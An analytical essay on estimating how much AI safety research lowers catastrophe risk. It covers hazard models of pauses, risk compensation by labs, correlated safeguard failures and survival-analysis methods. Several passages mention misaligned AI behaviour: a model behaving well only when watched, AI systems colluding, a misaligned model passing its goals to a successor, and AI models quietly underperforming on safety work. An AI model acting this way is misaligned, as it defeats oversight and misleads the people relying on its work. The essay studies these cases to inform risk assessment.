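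The yield depends mainly on the ratio between the two cumulative hazards, so the forecaster's overall pessimism affects it much less. Someone who put the risk at 25 percent at full speed and 10 percent after the pause would arrive at nearly the same figure. People who disagree widely about the danger could therefore agree on the value of research. They could also all be wrong, because their judgments don't rest on any observed effect of research on hazard. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured the yield and describes the scenario's figures as judgments, not estimates.

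### How productive the research would have to be

Because the yield is unknown, Gan asks what it would have to be for a given policy to work. The policy must keep the monthly hazard below the ceiling. It also can't delay any stage of development by more than 12 months, because a longer delay could let a rival country overtake.

The final model is the hardest to protect. Without any safety knowledge, its use alone would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Bringing that hazard down to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings, or 4.05 log-hazard units. At the fitted yield, a lab that put all its compute into safety research would gain 0.236 units a month, enough to halve the hazard every 2.9 months. It would need at least 17.2 months to reach the ceiling.

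At the fitted yield, the minimum time is 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months available for development. The minimum time is inversely proportional to the yield, so it exceeds 30 months if the yield falls below 0.57 (17.2 ÷ 30) of the fitted value. This means that no policy can keep both promises if a month of research removes less than about 4.8 percent of later hazard.

This bound is generous, because a lab that spends everything on safety never develops the final model. Gan therefore looks for a policy that would work. The lab spends a year on safety research alone, during which its compute quadruples. It can then repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend the rest on safety research. This policy keeps both promises if the yield is at least 0.69 of the fitted value, or about 5.8 percent a month. At that yield, it leaves an 8 percent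 chance of catastrophe. For yields between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value, nobody has shown whether a policy exists that keeps both promises.

Under this policy, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. Much of that loss comes from uncertainty about the yield of safety research. If a regulator could rule out yields below the fitted value, the loss could be as low as 4.1 percent under a policy of this kind.

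A ceiling can also increase the risk of catastrophe if safety research has a low yield. Gan tests a rule that slows a lab just enough to stay under the ceiling, where that is possible, and moves the freed compute to safety. With half the fitted yield, and the probability of catastrophe at full speed still set at 75 percent, the rule delays development by 25 months and raises that probability to 82 percent. With a quarter of the yield, the delay is 52 months and the probability is 95 percent. The probability rises because the lab is exposed to the hazard for far longer, even though the monthly hazard is lower than at full speed.

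This result depends partly on an assumption Gan needs to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent, that models are less dangerous in themselves when research is weaker. If their danger stays the same and only the yield is halved, full-speed development carries a 94 percent risk, and the rule lowers it to 88 percent while the delay grows to 33 months. A weak yield misses the deadline either way, but whether the ceiling still reduces risk depends on an assumption that no one can check.

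### What labs do with safer models

Three companion papers by Gan use the same yield and suggest that people could get less protection than it implies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) looks at three competing labs. Each wants to arrive early to improve its chance of commercial leadership, but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. When safety research becomes more productive, speed becomes less dangerous, so the labs go faster.

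If the yield rises by a quarter in Gan's model, the labs raise the share of compute they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 66 percent. It would have fallen to 63 percent if the labs had kept their old speed. Across the yields Gan tries above the fitted value, the labs' speeding up offsets between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. Even an accurate measurement of the yield would therefore overstate how much safer people become, unless it allowed for the labs' response.

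*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of development unchanged. Taking it from capability research delays stronger models and gives knowledge more time to accumulate, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the dangerous period, and most of the extra research happens early, the probability falls from 75 to 51 percent. Slowing capability research as well lowers it by less than one more percentage point. Slowing helps more if much of safety progress mainly needs time and no dedicated compute.

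*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a pause agreed between two rival countries. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats could catch up or pull ahead ever faster, and guarding against this becomes more expensive. In Gan's example, the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9. If both also commit to safety research that the other can verify, it lasts until month 25.5, since each has more to gain from continuing. Halving the cost of monitoring helps more, extending the agreement to month 31.8. Gan assumes that the less advanced country's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's, so the yield differs between countries even within one scenario.

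### Whether the yield stays constant

Gan's main scenario holds the yield of a month of safety research constant while models go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything. This assumption is convenient but unlikely to be true. Gan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan sees this as grounds for optimism, but not as a number that a regulator can use.

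Gan also tests a yield that triples over the period. The best time for a 12-month pause in this scenario is still the very beginning, where it cuts the probability of catastrophe by about 60 percentage points. By the time the yield has risen much, some of the danger has already passed, and pausing with the model then in use is far more dangerous. Waiting helps substantially only if early knowledge also loses much of its value for later models. Bostrom's windfall favours a later pause, when research is most productive, but it is a much larger increase than a tripling. The two results are therefore consistent, and they show how much the best timing depends on the size of the increase.

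A rising yield also makes Gan's bounds less informative. The minimum needed to keep both promises drops from 0.57 to 0.22 of the fitted starting value, because it is calculated as if a lab could learn at its fastest future rate from the first day. The policy of learning first still needs 0.64. Between 0.22 and 0.64, a regulator who knew only the starting yield could not tell whether a lab could keep both promises.

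The yield might also depend on the amount of compute, not just the share. In the main scenario, 5 percent of a lab's compute produces the same knowledge each month even though the total grows eightfold over 18 months. Gan tests an alternative in which the part of learning that uses compute grows with it. The effect of a safety rule depends on which assumption about safety research is right. One proposed rule, which reserves a quarter of compute for safety and restricts capability research, lowers the probability of catastrophe by 59 percentage points in the main scenario, by 71 in the alternative, and by only 15 if the yield is constant at a quarter of its level in the main scenario.

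Whatever speeds up AI research in general also may not speed up safety research equally. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI models did less useful work on safety than they could, cutting the yield to 0.6 of its fitted value. That lies between Gan's two bounds, where no one knows whether any policy can keep both promises. A lab could also easily miss the shortfall if it counted only the compute or months spent on safety, because it would record the work as done.

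## Why equal amounts of safety work remove unequal amounts of risk

In Gan's main scenario, a month of research at the usual effort cuts later hazard by 8.3 percent, no matter what work came before it. Real research is unlikely to be so regular. Some problems are solved only after years of work, some new safeguards fail for the same reason as existing ones, and a method that works on today's models may not work on stronger ones. Developers may also respond to safer models by taking more risks with them.

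### Years that seem to achieve nothing

Suppose alignment needs between 10 and 20 years of work, with every length in that range equally likely, and that launching a superintelligent system before the work is finished means catastrophe. For the first 10 years, the risk of catastrophe from an immediate launch stays at 100 percent. It then falls by 10 percentage points a year and reaches zero in year 20.

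Anyone tracking this risk in year nine would have seen no progress, and might reasonably have proposed spending the money elsewhere. After year ten, progress would seem to speed up if measured as a share of the remaining risk. The risk falls by 10 percent in the eleventh year, 11 percent in the twelfth, 50 percent in the nineteenth and 100 percent in the twentieth, although the same amount of work is done each year.

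The early years were still necessary. If the launch is due after 15 years, the risk is 50 percent, and losing any one of those years, including the first, would raise it to 60 percent. By that measure, each year removes 10 points of risk, so the 15 years add up to 150 points, even though together they remove only 50. Anyone scoring individual projects has to decide how to split that credit. If the launch is due after eight years, the same early work removes no risk, because eight years of work is too little to lower it.

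The rate can't be fixed here, but a forecast of the risk at the planned launch date can replace it. That forecast would stay at 50 percent from year one to year nine, so it wouldn't show progress either, but it would rise by 10 points as soon as the field lost a year.

It would also help if researchers could tell when they had done enough safety work. In *safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) points out that uncertainty about how much a technology needs may narrow as the work proceeds, or persist if researchers see nothing that resolves it. In the example, developers who can recognise a solution could launch safely after 15 years on average, while those who can't would have to wait the full 20 years to be sure.

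A range of 10 to 20 years is also very narrow. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2025) uses Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial problems through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, an open question in computer science. Suppose the work needed is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and each doubling in that range is equally likely to bring success. Every doubling then removes about 10 percentage points of risk, but the first takes 1,000 researcher-years and the last about 500,000. A tracker would show risk falling quickly at first and then more slowly, the reverse of the first example.

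### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a misaligned model can cause a catastrophe only if three independent safeguards all fail, and each fails in 10 percent of attempts. All three fail together in 0.1 percent of attempts. Halving one safeguard's failure rate lowers that risk by 0.05 percentage points. If the other two each failed half the time, the same improvement would lower the risk by 1.25 points, 25 times as much.

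A proportional rate handles this well. Improving one safeguard halves the total risk in both cases, and the contributions of the three safeguards add up in logarithmic units. But this works only if the safeguards fail independently.

Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance of some condition that defeats all three safeguards at once, such as a model that has learned to behave well whenever it might be watched. The total risk rises from 0.1 to 1.1 percent, and halving one safeguard's own failure rate cuts that total by less than 5 percent instead of 50. Testing each safeguard separately would barely reveal the difference, because each would fail 10.9 percent of the time instead of 10.

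In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask how far this applies to alignment. They compare seven techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in capability, early deception by the model, or collusion between AI systems. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models. One trains a model on human ratings, another trains it on ratings from an AI system, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three could fail under the same five conditions, and the second and third could also fail through collusion. Six of the seven techniques could fail because a model generalises dangerously from its alignment training.

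Dung and Mai call these judgments exploratory, and the table doesn't show how likely each condition is. Two techniques that share a weakness on paper might still fail on different occasions. But the table suggests where additional work would help most. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty, have mostly different weaknesses. If the two can be combined, dangerous generalisation by the model is the only one of the seven conditions that both are clearly vulnerable to.

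In the example with a shared cause, adding a fourth safeguard that fails half the time, but is unaffected by the shared cause, would cut the total risk from 1.1 to 0.55 percent. Perfecting one of the original three against everything except the shared cause would cut it only to 1.0 percent. A tracker that scored each safeguard by its own success rate would favour the second project, even though it removes less risk. To correct the rate, evaluators would have to test the safeguards together on models that have the suspected shared fault, and they can do that only for faults they have thought of.

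### Whether protection carries over to stronger models

Gan's main scenario assumes that everything a lab learns about safety keeps its full value. In an alternative, Gan lets knowledge fade as capability grows:

dS/dt = σ(F) × y(s) − d × (dF/dt) × S

The new last term reduces knowledge in proportion to the capability gained. With d set to ln 2, half of what a lab knows at the start of the dangerous period still applies to the final model. A month of research at the start cuts the first model's hazard by 8.3 percent, the hazard halfway up the capability scale by 5.9 percent, and the final model's by 4.2 percent. Because most of the danger comes late, that month removes only a little over 5 percent of the total hazard over the period. A rate measured on the first model, though accurate for that model, would therefore be far too high for the whole period.

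This changes several of Gan's results:

| | All knowledge carries over | Half carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the probability of catastrophe from a 12-month pause at the start | 60 points | 44 points |
| Effect of a rule that slows labs to stay under the ceiling | Falls by 10.5 points | Rises by 1.9 points |
| Lowest yield at which no policy is ruled out | 0.57 of the fitted value | 0.49 |
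| Yield at which learning first keeps both promises | 0.69 of the fitted value | 1.07 |

The two promises are the ceiling on monthly hazard and the 12-month limit on delay. With half the knowledge lost, the fitted yield itself falls in the gap where nobody knows whether any policy can keep both. (The lower bound drops because Gan resets the danger of the models so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk.)

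If the yield also triples as models improve, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Pausing then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for pausing immediately. But neither pause meets the ceiling. An immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months to bring the later models under the ceiling, nearly three times the limit on delay.

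In principle, researchers could measure a gradual loss of this kind by applying the same safety method to successive generations of models, recording how much of its effect survives each time, and stating the rate separately for each level of capability. This measurement fails if the loss comes all at once. Nate Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's capabilities begin to generalise very widely but its alignment does not, and many of its existing alignment properties probably break.

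Suppose research would cut the hazard of the critical step tenfold if it works, lowering the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 13 percent, but there is a 30 percent chance that none of it works on a superhuman system. The overall probability is then 32 percent. A second tenfold cut would lower it only to 23 percent, and no further cut could bring it below 22.5. Reducing the chance that none of the research works from 30 to 20 percent would achieve nearly as much as the second tenfold cut.

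Hubinger thought most language models of late 2025 were pretty well aligned but had not yet posed the hardest problems. People could still check directly what a model was doing. The misaligned behaviour seen so far was easy to detect, partly because models often wrote down their bad reasoning. Companies had also done little training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which could reward a model for gathering power. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, made a similar point in Transformer's article, describing this as alignment "on easy mode".

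Good results on one threat are weak evidence about another that has not yet had a chance to appear. In early 2024, Hubinger gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that training on text prediction alone would produce catastrophic misalignment, and a 20 to 25 percent chance that training on long tasks would. After companies scaled up text prediction a great deal without trouble, Hubinger lowered the first estimate to 1 to 5 percent but remained most concerned about training on long tasks, because it had hardly been tried.

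The case for continuity is that developers rarely have to leap from a weak model to a superhuman one. Each well-aligned model can help people supervise the next, somewhat stronger one, and developers can learn from their failures as bridge engineers do. This seems a good reason to expect some protection to carry over from one model to the next. The argument is weaker if a misaligned model helps design its successor, because it could pass on its goals before anyone noticed.

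People also disagree about whether the gap between one model and the next is growing. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, but the logarithm of that length has grown steadily, and so have some scores that rank models by how often one beats another. A rate of safety progress per unit of capability would therefore depend on the scale evaluators chose. Researchers can partly test for a break in advance by building model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known fault. Hubinger proposes using them to study misalignment from long tasks before it appears in ordinary training.

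### When the cost of safety peaks

Stronger models may need additional safety methods even if the old ones keep working. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes problems that engineers can solve once from problems that keep growing. Fire-resistant materials protect much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind, while computer security needs constant work because new systems bring new weaknesses. The "safety tax" is the investment in safety needed at a given capability, as a share of the investment in capability. Cotton-Barratt expects that this share will typically rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level.

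In this invented example, a developer always spends 10 percent as much on safety as on capability. All amounts are running totals.

| Capability investment | Safety investment needed | Safety tax | Safety investment made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 percent | 10 |
| 200 | 16 | 8 percent | 20 |
| 400 | 80 | 20 percent | 40 |
| 800 | 80 | 10 percent | 80 |

At the second level, the developer has done more safety work than the model needs, so comparing the two figures would look reassuring. At the third level, it has done only half of what is needed. Spending 15 percent throughout would still leave it short at the peak, but 20 percent would be enough. By the fourth level, a steady 10 percent is enough again, but the developer has to survive the third level first.

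Cotton-Barratt thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as capable as people have few ways to cause an irreversible disaster on their own, and by the time much stronger ones exist, researchers may have worked out most of the theory for controlling them. In between, AI might speed up capability research more than safety research, because progress in capability is easier to score. This is all quite speculative, and a new way of building AI could create a second peak.

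Analysts can partly fix the rate by comparing the safety work done with what the next level of capability will need, instead of what the current level needs, but they have to estimate that need before the model exists. Developers must also be willing to pay for the work, and the better safeguards may be more expensive. Of the techniques that Dung and Mai compare, the two with the fewest weaknesses apart from cost are the only two with a clearly high safety tax, which gives a company in a race a strong incentive to avoid them.

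### How developers respond to safer models

Science Serving Society, a website with material on traffic safety, gives the example of a redesigned guardrail that engineers expect to cut deaths by 10 percent among drivers who hit it. That figure is the engineering effect, the change in safety if everyone drives as before. Drivers who feel safer may drive faster, which economists call risk compensation. The racing labs described earlier lost part of their safety gain this way.

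The offset can exceed 100 percent. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Philip Trammell has outside researchers do an amount S of safety work, after which a lab chooses a capability C. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S). The lab's payoff is C + k if the system is safe and zero if it causes a catastrophe, where k is the value the lab places on life without AI. The lab therefore maximises

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

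and the best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. With k equal to 1, the probability of catastrophe is:

| Safety work | If capability stays at 1 | At the capability the lab chooses | The same, with capability capped at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 39 percent | 39 percent | 39 percent |
| 4 | 22 percent | 53 percent | 53 percent |
| 8 | 12 percent | 58 percent | 31 percent |
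| 16 | 6 percent | 61 percent | 17 percent |
| 32 | 3 percent | 62 percent | 9 percent |

With very little safety work, the lab builds nothing, because even a weak system would be too dangerous. More safety work makes building worthwhile, but the lab then raises capability enough to outweigh the gain in safety. Risk measured at a fixed capability would fall with every doubling of safety work, while the actual risk kept rising.

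The last column is probably more realistic for a mature technology. A lab can gain only so much from recklessness, and once it reaches that limit, safety work starts to lower the risk. Trammell sees this pattern in aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once people were flying regularly, further safety work greatly reduced the risk per flight.

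It is doubtful that any of this applies to AI now. A commenter objected that a lab can relax only if it is holding back, and that AI developers didn't seem to be holding back much. Trammell agreed, but thought this had a good chance of changing once developers could build systems with enormous benefits and a large risk. The evidence from other fields is mixed. Compensation seems to be especially strong in NASCAR racing, where a little extra speed can win a race, but many studies elsewhere have found little or none. The effect is also hard to see because a lab may take years to respond to a safety method.

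A lab that overestimates how much safety work has been done can make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose outside researchers have done 8 units of safety work but the lab believes they have done 16. In Trammell's model without the cap, the lab would choose a capability of 15 instead of 7, and the probability of catastrophe would be 85 percent instead of 58 percent. Publishing an overly optimistic rate of risk reduction could therefore increase the risk.

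Compensation can also work through a second developer. In Binder's example, a safety technique raises total risk by making a threatened government willing to launch. But the example depends on something otherwise holding the government back. If its launch risk were already falling from 12 percent by 10 percent a year, it would reach the acceptable 9 percent in about three years, long before a more patient project was ready. The technique would then make the government's launch earlier and slightly safer.

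Reporting risk at a fixed capability is still worthwhile because it isolates the engineering effect. Estimating the actual change in risk also requires recording what developers build and how widely they use it, and predicting how the next safety improvement will change both.

*AI Safety* (2024) argues that safety work can do harm by delaying a failure until AI systems are more powerful. It compares AI developers to a rock climber whose chalk helps her climb higher. If she is certain to fall, she is better off falling early and breaking a few bones than falling later from a greater height. The argument assumes that a failure will come, that it will do more damage the more powerful the system is, and that the safety measure only postpones it.

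The assumption that failure is certain is the weakest, since much safety research aims to prevent failure entirely. But prevention may have to be very reliable. If an early failure does 1 unit of harm and a late one does 100, a measure that replaces a certain early failure with a chance of the late one reduces expected harm only if that chance is below 1 percent. An early failure may also lead developers to fix the fault or governments to step in. Fewer minor incidents are therefore good news only if the measures that prevented them will also work on stronger systems.

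## What survival analysis can and cannot estimate here

The hazard rates in Gan's and Bostrom's models are assumptions. Doctors and engineers can often estimate hazard rates from records of patients who died or machines that broke down. Their methods, known as survival analysis, need many similar units, a fair number of failures, and the time each unit spent at risk.

### Estimating a hazard from many units

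Suppose an engineer watches ten identical pumps for six months. One fails after two months and another after five. The factory sells two working pumps after three months, and the other six are still running at the end. These eight pumps are "censored", which means the engineer knows only that each lasted at least as long as it was watched.

Dividing the two failures by the exposure, 49 pump-months, gives a hazard of about 0.04 a month. This assumes that the hazard is steady.

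The Kaplan–Meier curve does not make that assumption. It starts at 100 percent and, at each failure, is multiplied by the share of units still under observation that did not fail. After the first failure it is 9/10. Only seven pumps are under observation when the second one fails, so the curve falls to 9/10 × 6/7, or 77 percent. Leaving out the two sold pumps would have given 75 percent, and counting them as survivors 80 percent.

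The curve is reliable only if the sold pumps were no more likely to fail than the others. If the factory sold them because they rattled, the curve overstates how long pumps last. Records of AI models could have the same fault, since companies may withdraw the models that worry them most.

To compare two groups, researchers mostly use the proportional hazards model of the statistician David Cox:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βZ)

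Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, which can vary in any way over time. Z is 1 for treated units and 0 for the rest, and e^β is the hazard ratio. If the ratio is 0.5, treatment halves the hazard at every moment. Gan's main scenario makes the same kind of assumption about safety research, but the version with fading knowledge does not.

A statistician estimates β from the moments of failure. If five treated and five untreated pumps are running, and treatment halves the hazard, the next pump to fail has a one-in-three chance of being a treated one. The statistician picks the β that best fits all the failures. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten failures for each factor in the model.

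Researchers can apply these methods to AI systems when failures are common and tests are easy to repeat. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, put AI agents through 84,540 runs of a game based on the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for a bigger reward. Each agent had 20 chances to take the small reward, and a run in which it never did counts as censored at step 20. About one agent in six gave in, more than a third of them right at the start. With this much data, the researchers could estimate a separate baseline hazard for each step and tell that letting agents see one another's choices made almost no difference to how often they gave in.

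### One world and no catastrophe

For an irreversible loss of control over AI, the only unit to observe is our world, and it has not failed. Its Kaplan–Meier curve is a flat line at 100 percent. Cox's method needs failures to estimate β, and there have been none. A failure would not make β estimable either. With only one world at risk, the probability that a given failure happened in that world is 100 percent whatever the value of β, so the failure couldn't show whether safety research had helped.

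A record without failures can still put an upper limit on the risk. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. This bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This "rule of three" is standard in medicine. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

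After 36 months of AI use without a loss of control, the upper bound on the risk is 3/36, or 8.3 percent a month. A steady risk at that level would mean a 65 percent chance of catastrophe each year, so the record rules out very little. Showing that the risk was below the AI Futures Project's proposed cap of 1 percent a month would take 300 months, or 25 years, without a catastrophe and with the level of danger unchanged.

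Counting smaller units doesn't tighten the bound on the combined hazard. A million copies of a model running for 36 months make 36 million copy-months, so the bound on one copy's monthly hazard is 3 in 36 million. Multiplying by the million copies gives a bound on their combined hazard of 3/36 a month, the same as before.

The rule also assumes that the trials are alike. In Gan's scenario, the world has a 71 percent chance of getting through the first fifteen months. Applying the rule at that point would give a bound of 0.20 a month, but three months later the hazard is 1.20 a month, six times the bound.

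*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before treating a count of zero harms as reassuring. This matters for AI because people might miss the early steps of a loss of control.

### How a hazard can fall without any safety work

Another year without an event would lower the bound in the example from 8.3 to 6.3 percent a month, even if nobody did any safety research that year. Better statistics wouldn't remove this effect, because survival changes what people should expect.

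Imagine that half of all possible worlds carry a hazard of 0.20 a year and the other half carry none. The average hazard at the start is 0.10. After t years, all the safe worlds are left but only a share e^(−0.20t) of the dangerous ones, so the average among the survivors is

0.20 × e^(−0.20t) ÷ (1 + e^(−0.20t))

| Years survived | Dangerous worlds, as a share of survivors | Average hazard a year |
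|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 0.100 |
| 2 | 40 percent | 0.080 |
| 5 | 27 percent | 0.054 |
| 10 | 12 percent | 0.024 |

The average hazard falls by 46 percent in five years, although no world has become safer. The dangerous worlds that remain still face a hazard of 0.20 a year. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) gives a medical example in which half the patients carry an undiscovered gene that raises their yearly hazard from 0.1 to 0.5. The average hazard starts at 0.3 and falls towards 0.1 as the carriers die.

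People living in one of these worlds don't know which kind it is, so they can reasonably expect a hazard of 0.10 at first and 0.054 after five quiet years. They would be wrong only if they attributed the decline to safety research.

The same selection can also make research look less effective than it was. If safety research had halved the hazard in the dangerous worlds from the beginning, the average hazard after five years would be 0.038 instead of 0.054, a reduction of only 30 percent. The average falls by less than half because the research helps more of the dangerous worlds survive, and those worlds raise the average.

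Selection matters more when catastrophe is more likely, so people who share the AI Futures Project's fears can't ignore it. If the dangerous worlds had a hazard of 0.02 a year instead of 0.20, five years of survival would lower the average hazard by only 5 percent, which people who think the danger is small can mostly ignore.

A similar problem has come up in research on AI agents, which succeed less often at longer tasks. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent faces a constant hazard of failure for each minute the task would take a person. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time is then its half-life, and it should succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long. Later analyses fitted curves in which the hazard falls as a task goes on, and Ord came to agree.

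*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a survival curve for all tasks together can suggest a falling hazard even if the hazard within each task is constant or rising. This can happen because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and an agent's successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones.

Running the same task twice helps to show whether an agent fails by chance or because some tasks are beyond it. Consider an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of some length. If each run is a coin toss, both runs succeed 25 percent of the time. If half the tasks are certain successes and half are impossible, both runs succeed 50 percent of the time. Zhao still has to assume that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be in a short one. But in four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models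 less accurate on the first steps that both versions shared. Researchers can test such assumptions about agents with more experiments, but they cannot rerun the history of AI to test similar assumptions about how risk changes over time.

### The hormone trial

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán's 2010 commentary *The Hazards of Hazard Ratios* helped make selection among survivors a prominent issue in medicine. Its main example is a trial from the US Women's Health Initiative that randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. The organisers stopped the trial early because the hormones' overall risks exceeded their benefits.

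Manson, Hsia and colleagues (2003), in *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease*, reported an overall hazard ratio for heart disease of 1.24. The yearly figures were much less uniform:

| Year of the trial | Cases per 10,000 women a year, hormones | Cases per 10,000 women a year, placebo | Hazard ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 29 | 1.81 | 1.09–3.01 |
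| 2 | 45 | 35 | 1.34 | 0.82–2.18 |
| 3 | 23 | 19 | 1.27 | 0.64–2.50 |
| 4 | 39 | 32 | 1.25 | 0.74–2.12 |
| 5 | 41 | 28 | 1.45 | 0.81–2.59 |
| 6 and later | 37 | 56 | 0.70 | 0.42–1.14 |

Averaged over the whole trial, hormones raised a woman's hazard by about a quarter, but in the first year they raised it by about 80 percent. The average also depends on how long a trial runs. If this trial had ended after a year, the overall ratio would have been 1.81, but the apparently favourable later years lowered it. A single ratio for a new AI safeguard could hide early harm in the same way, for instance if developers made dangerous mistakes while learning to use it.

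Hernán argues that the yearly ratios don't establish that hormones harm women at first and protect them later, because the two groups are no longer comparable in the later years. If some women are especially prone to heart disease and hormones bring on their illness early, the women left in the hormone group are less prone to it than those left in the placebo group. The later ratio could then fall below 1 even if hormones were still harming everyone who took them. Manson and colleagues had given a similar warning in their own report.

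This may not have happened in the trial. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of trials of the same size, with the same number of cases and a constant true hazard ratio of 1.81. Some of the simulated women had a hidden susceptibility that multiplied their hazard by 25. Only one of 6,000 simulated trials produced an overall ratio as low as 1.24, and none produced a final ratio as low as 0.70. Under the most extreme assumptions, about 10 percent of the trials matched the overall ratio and 0.5 percent matched the final one. Mats Stensrud and others had argued from their own simulations that susceptibility might explain the pattern, but Abrahamowicz and colleagues consider the assumptions in that work medically implausible.

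Some of the decline probably occurred because women stopped the treatment, as 42 percent of the hormone group did. When Manson and colleagues stopped counting women six months after they quit their assigned pills or started other hormones, the overall ratio rose to 1.50. That is still well below 1.81, so the effect of the hormones may also have weakened over time. Chance may explain much of the last ratio in the decline, since its interval runs from 0.42 to 1.14.

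Selection was probably weak in the trial because only about 2 percent of the women developed heart disease. In the simulations, even a tenfold difference in susceptibility caused little distortion when fewer than 15 percent of people had the event. Selection could be much stronger in the AI scenarios where a falling hazard would matter most, such as Gan's, in which three quarters of worlds end in catastrophe.

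### Alternatives to the hazard ratio

A cumulative incidence curve shows the share of a group that has had the event by each date. In the hormone trial, roughly 49 women in 10,000 on hormones and 28 on placebo had developed heart disease by the end of the first year. By the end of the fourth year, the figures were about 154 and 112. Hormones had therefore caused about 42 extra cases per 10,000 women, half of them in the first year. The curves show this early harm without suggesting that hormones protected women later.

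Survival curves and risks at fixed dates also avoid selection bias, because they compare everyone who started, not just those who are left. Dumas and Stensrud recommend survival curves partly for this reason. Bartlett and colleagues defend the hazard ratio as a valid comparison between two populations but agree that risks at fixed dates are easier to interpret correctly. In the example with two kinds of world, the chance of catastrophe within five years is 32 percent without safety research and 20 percent with it. Those figures don't change as years pass without a catastrophe, as long as the forecaster counts from the same starting date.

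Another measure is restricted mean survival time, the average time without the event up to a chosen date, which equals the area under the survival curve up to that date. It shows differences in timing that the total risk would miss. The even and front-loaded paths described earlier both carry a 50 percent risk over ten years, but the average time without catastrophe in that period is 7.2 years on the even path and 5.5 on the front-loaded one. Dehbi, Royston and Hackshaw recommend a measure of this kind for trials in which the survival curves cross or take a long time to separate.

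Average survival time over a ten-year window, used as a measure of AI safety, can rise a lot through delay alone. A policy that delayed a catastrophe that was certain to happen from year two to year eight would raise the average from two years to eight. Those six years would be worth a great deal to the people living through them, but the policy would not improve anyone's chance of surviving the decade.

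Forecasters also have to allow for competing risks, which are events that make the one of interest impossible. A nuclear war might end AI development before anyone lost control of an AI system. If loss of control has a hazard of a per year and the competing disasters have a hazard of b, the probability of losing control within T years is

a ÷ (a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)T))

If the yearly hazard of an AI disaster (a) is 0.10 and that of other disasters (b) is 0.05, the probability that an AI disaster happens first within ten years is 52 percent. If b rises to 0.20, that probability drops to 32 percent, even though AI is as dangerous as before and the probability of either kind of disaster rises from 78 to 95 percent. A Kaplan–Meier curve that treated the other disasters as censoring would give 63 percent in both cases, which is the AI risk if those other disasters could not happen.

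Cumulative incidence curves split by outcome would suit reports on AI risk best. One curve would give the chance of losing control by each date, a second the chance of another disaster that ends AI development, and a third the chance that the danger has passed for good. Forecasters could draw the set twice from the same starting date, with and without the safety work they want to evaluate. The gap between the two loss-of-control curves would show how much the work reduces that risk, and the other curves would show whether a higher chance of a different disaster offsets the reduction.

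Restricted mean survival time could be a useful addition when a policy mainly delays a catastrophe. Forecasters would still need hazard rates to build the survival curves, and publishing those rates would show readers which months are riskiest. Neither measure makes up for the missing data. Medical researchers estimate survival curves from thousands of patients, whereas AI forecasters would have to rely on models and judgment.

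### A record that only survivors can read

Anyone who looks back at the history of AI will find no extinction in it, whether the hazard was high or low, because if AI had killed everyone, nobody would be left to look. Some people conclude that the clean record is no evidence of how large the hazard was. On that view, the survivors in the earlier example should still think a dangerous world is as likely as a safe one, and their expected hazard should stay at 0.10 after five years instead of falling to 0.054.

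The usual reply is to imagine a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. This reasoning is persuasive for people who were alive when the danger began. They could have predicted that they would certainly survive the next five years in a safe world but would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving in a dangerous one, so their survival is evidence that their world is safe. It is less clear whether the reasoning applies to dangers that came before there were people to make predictions.

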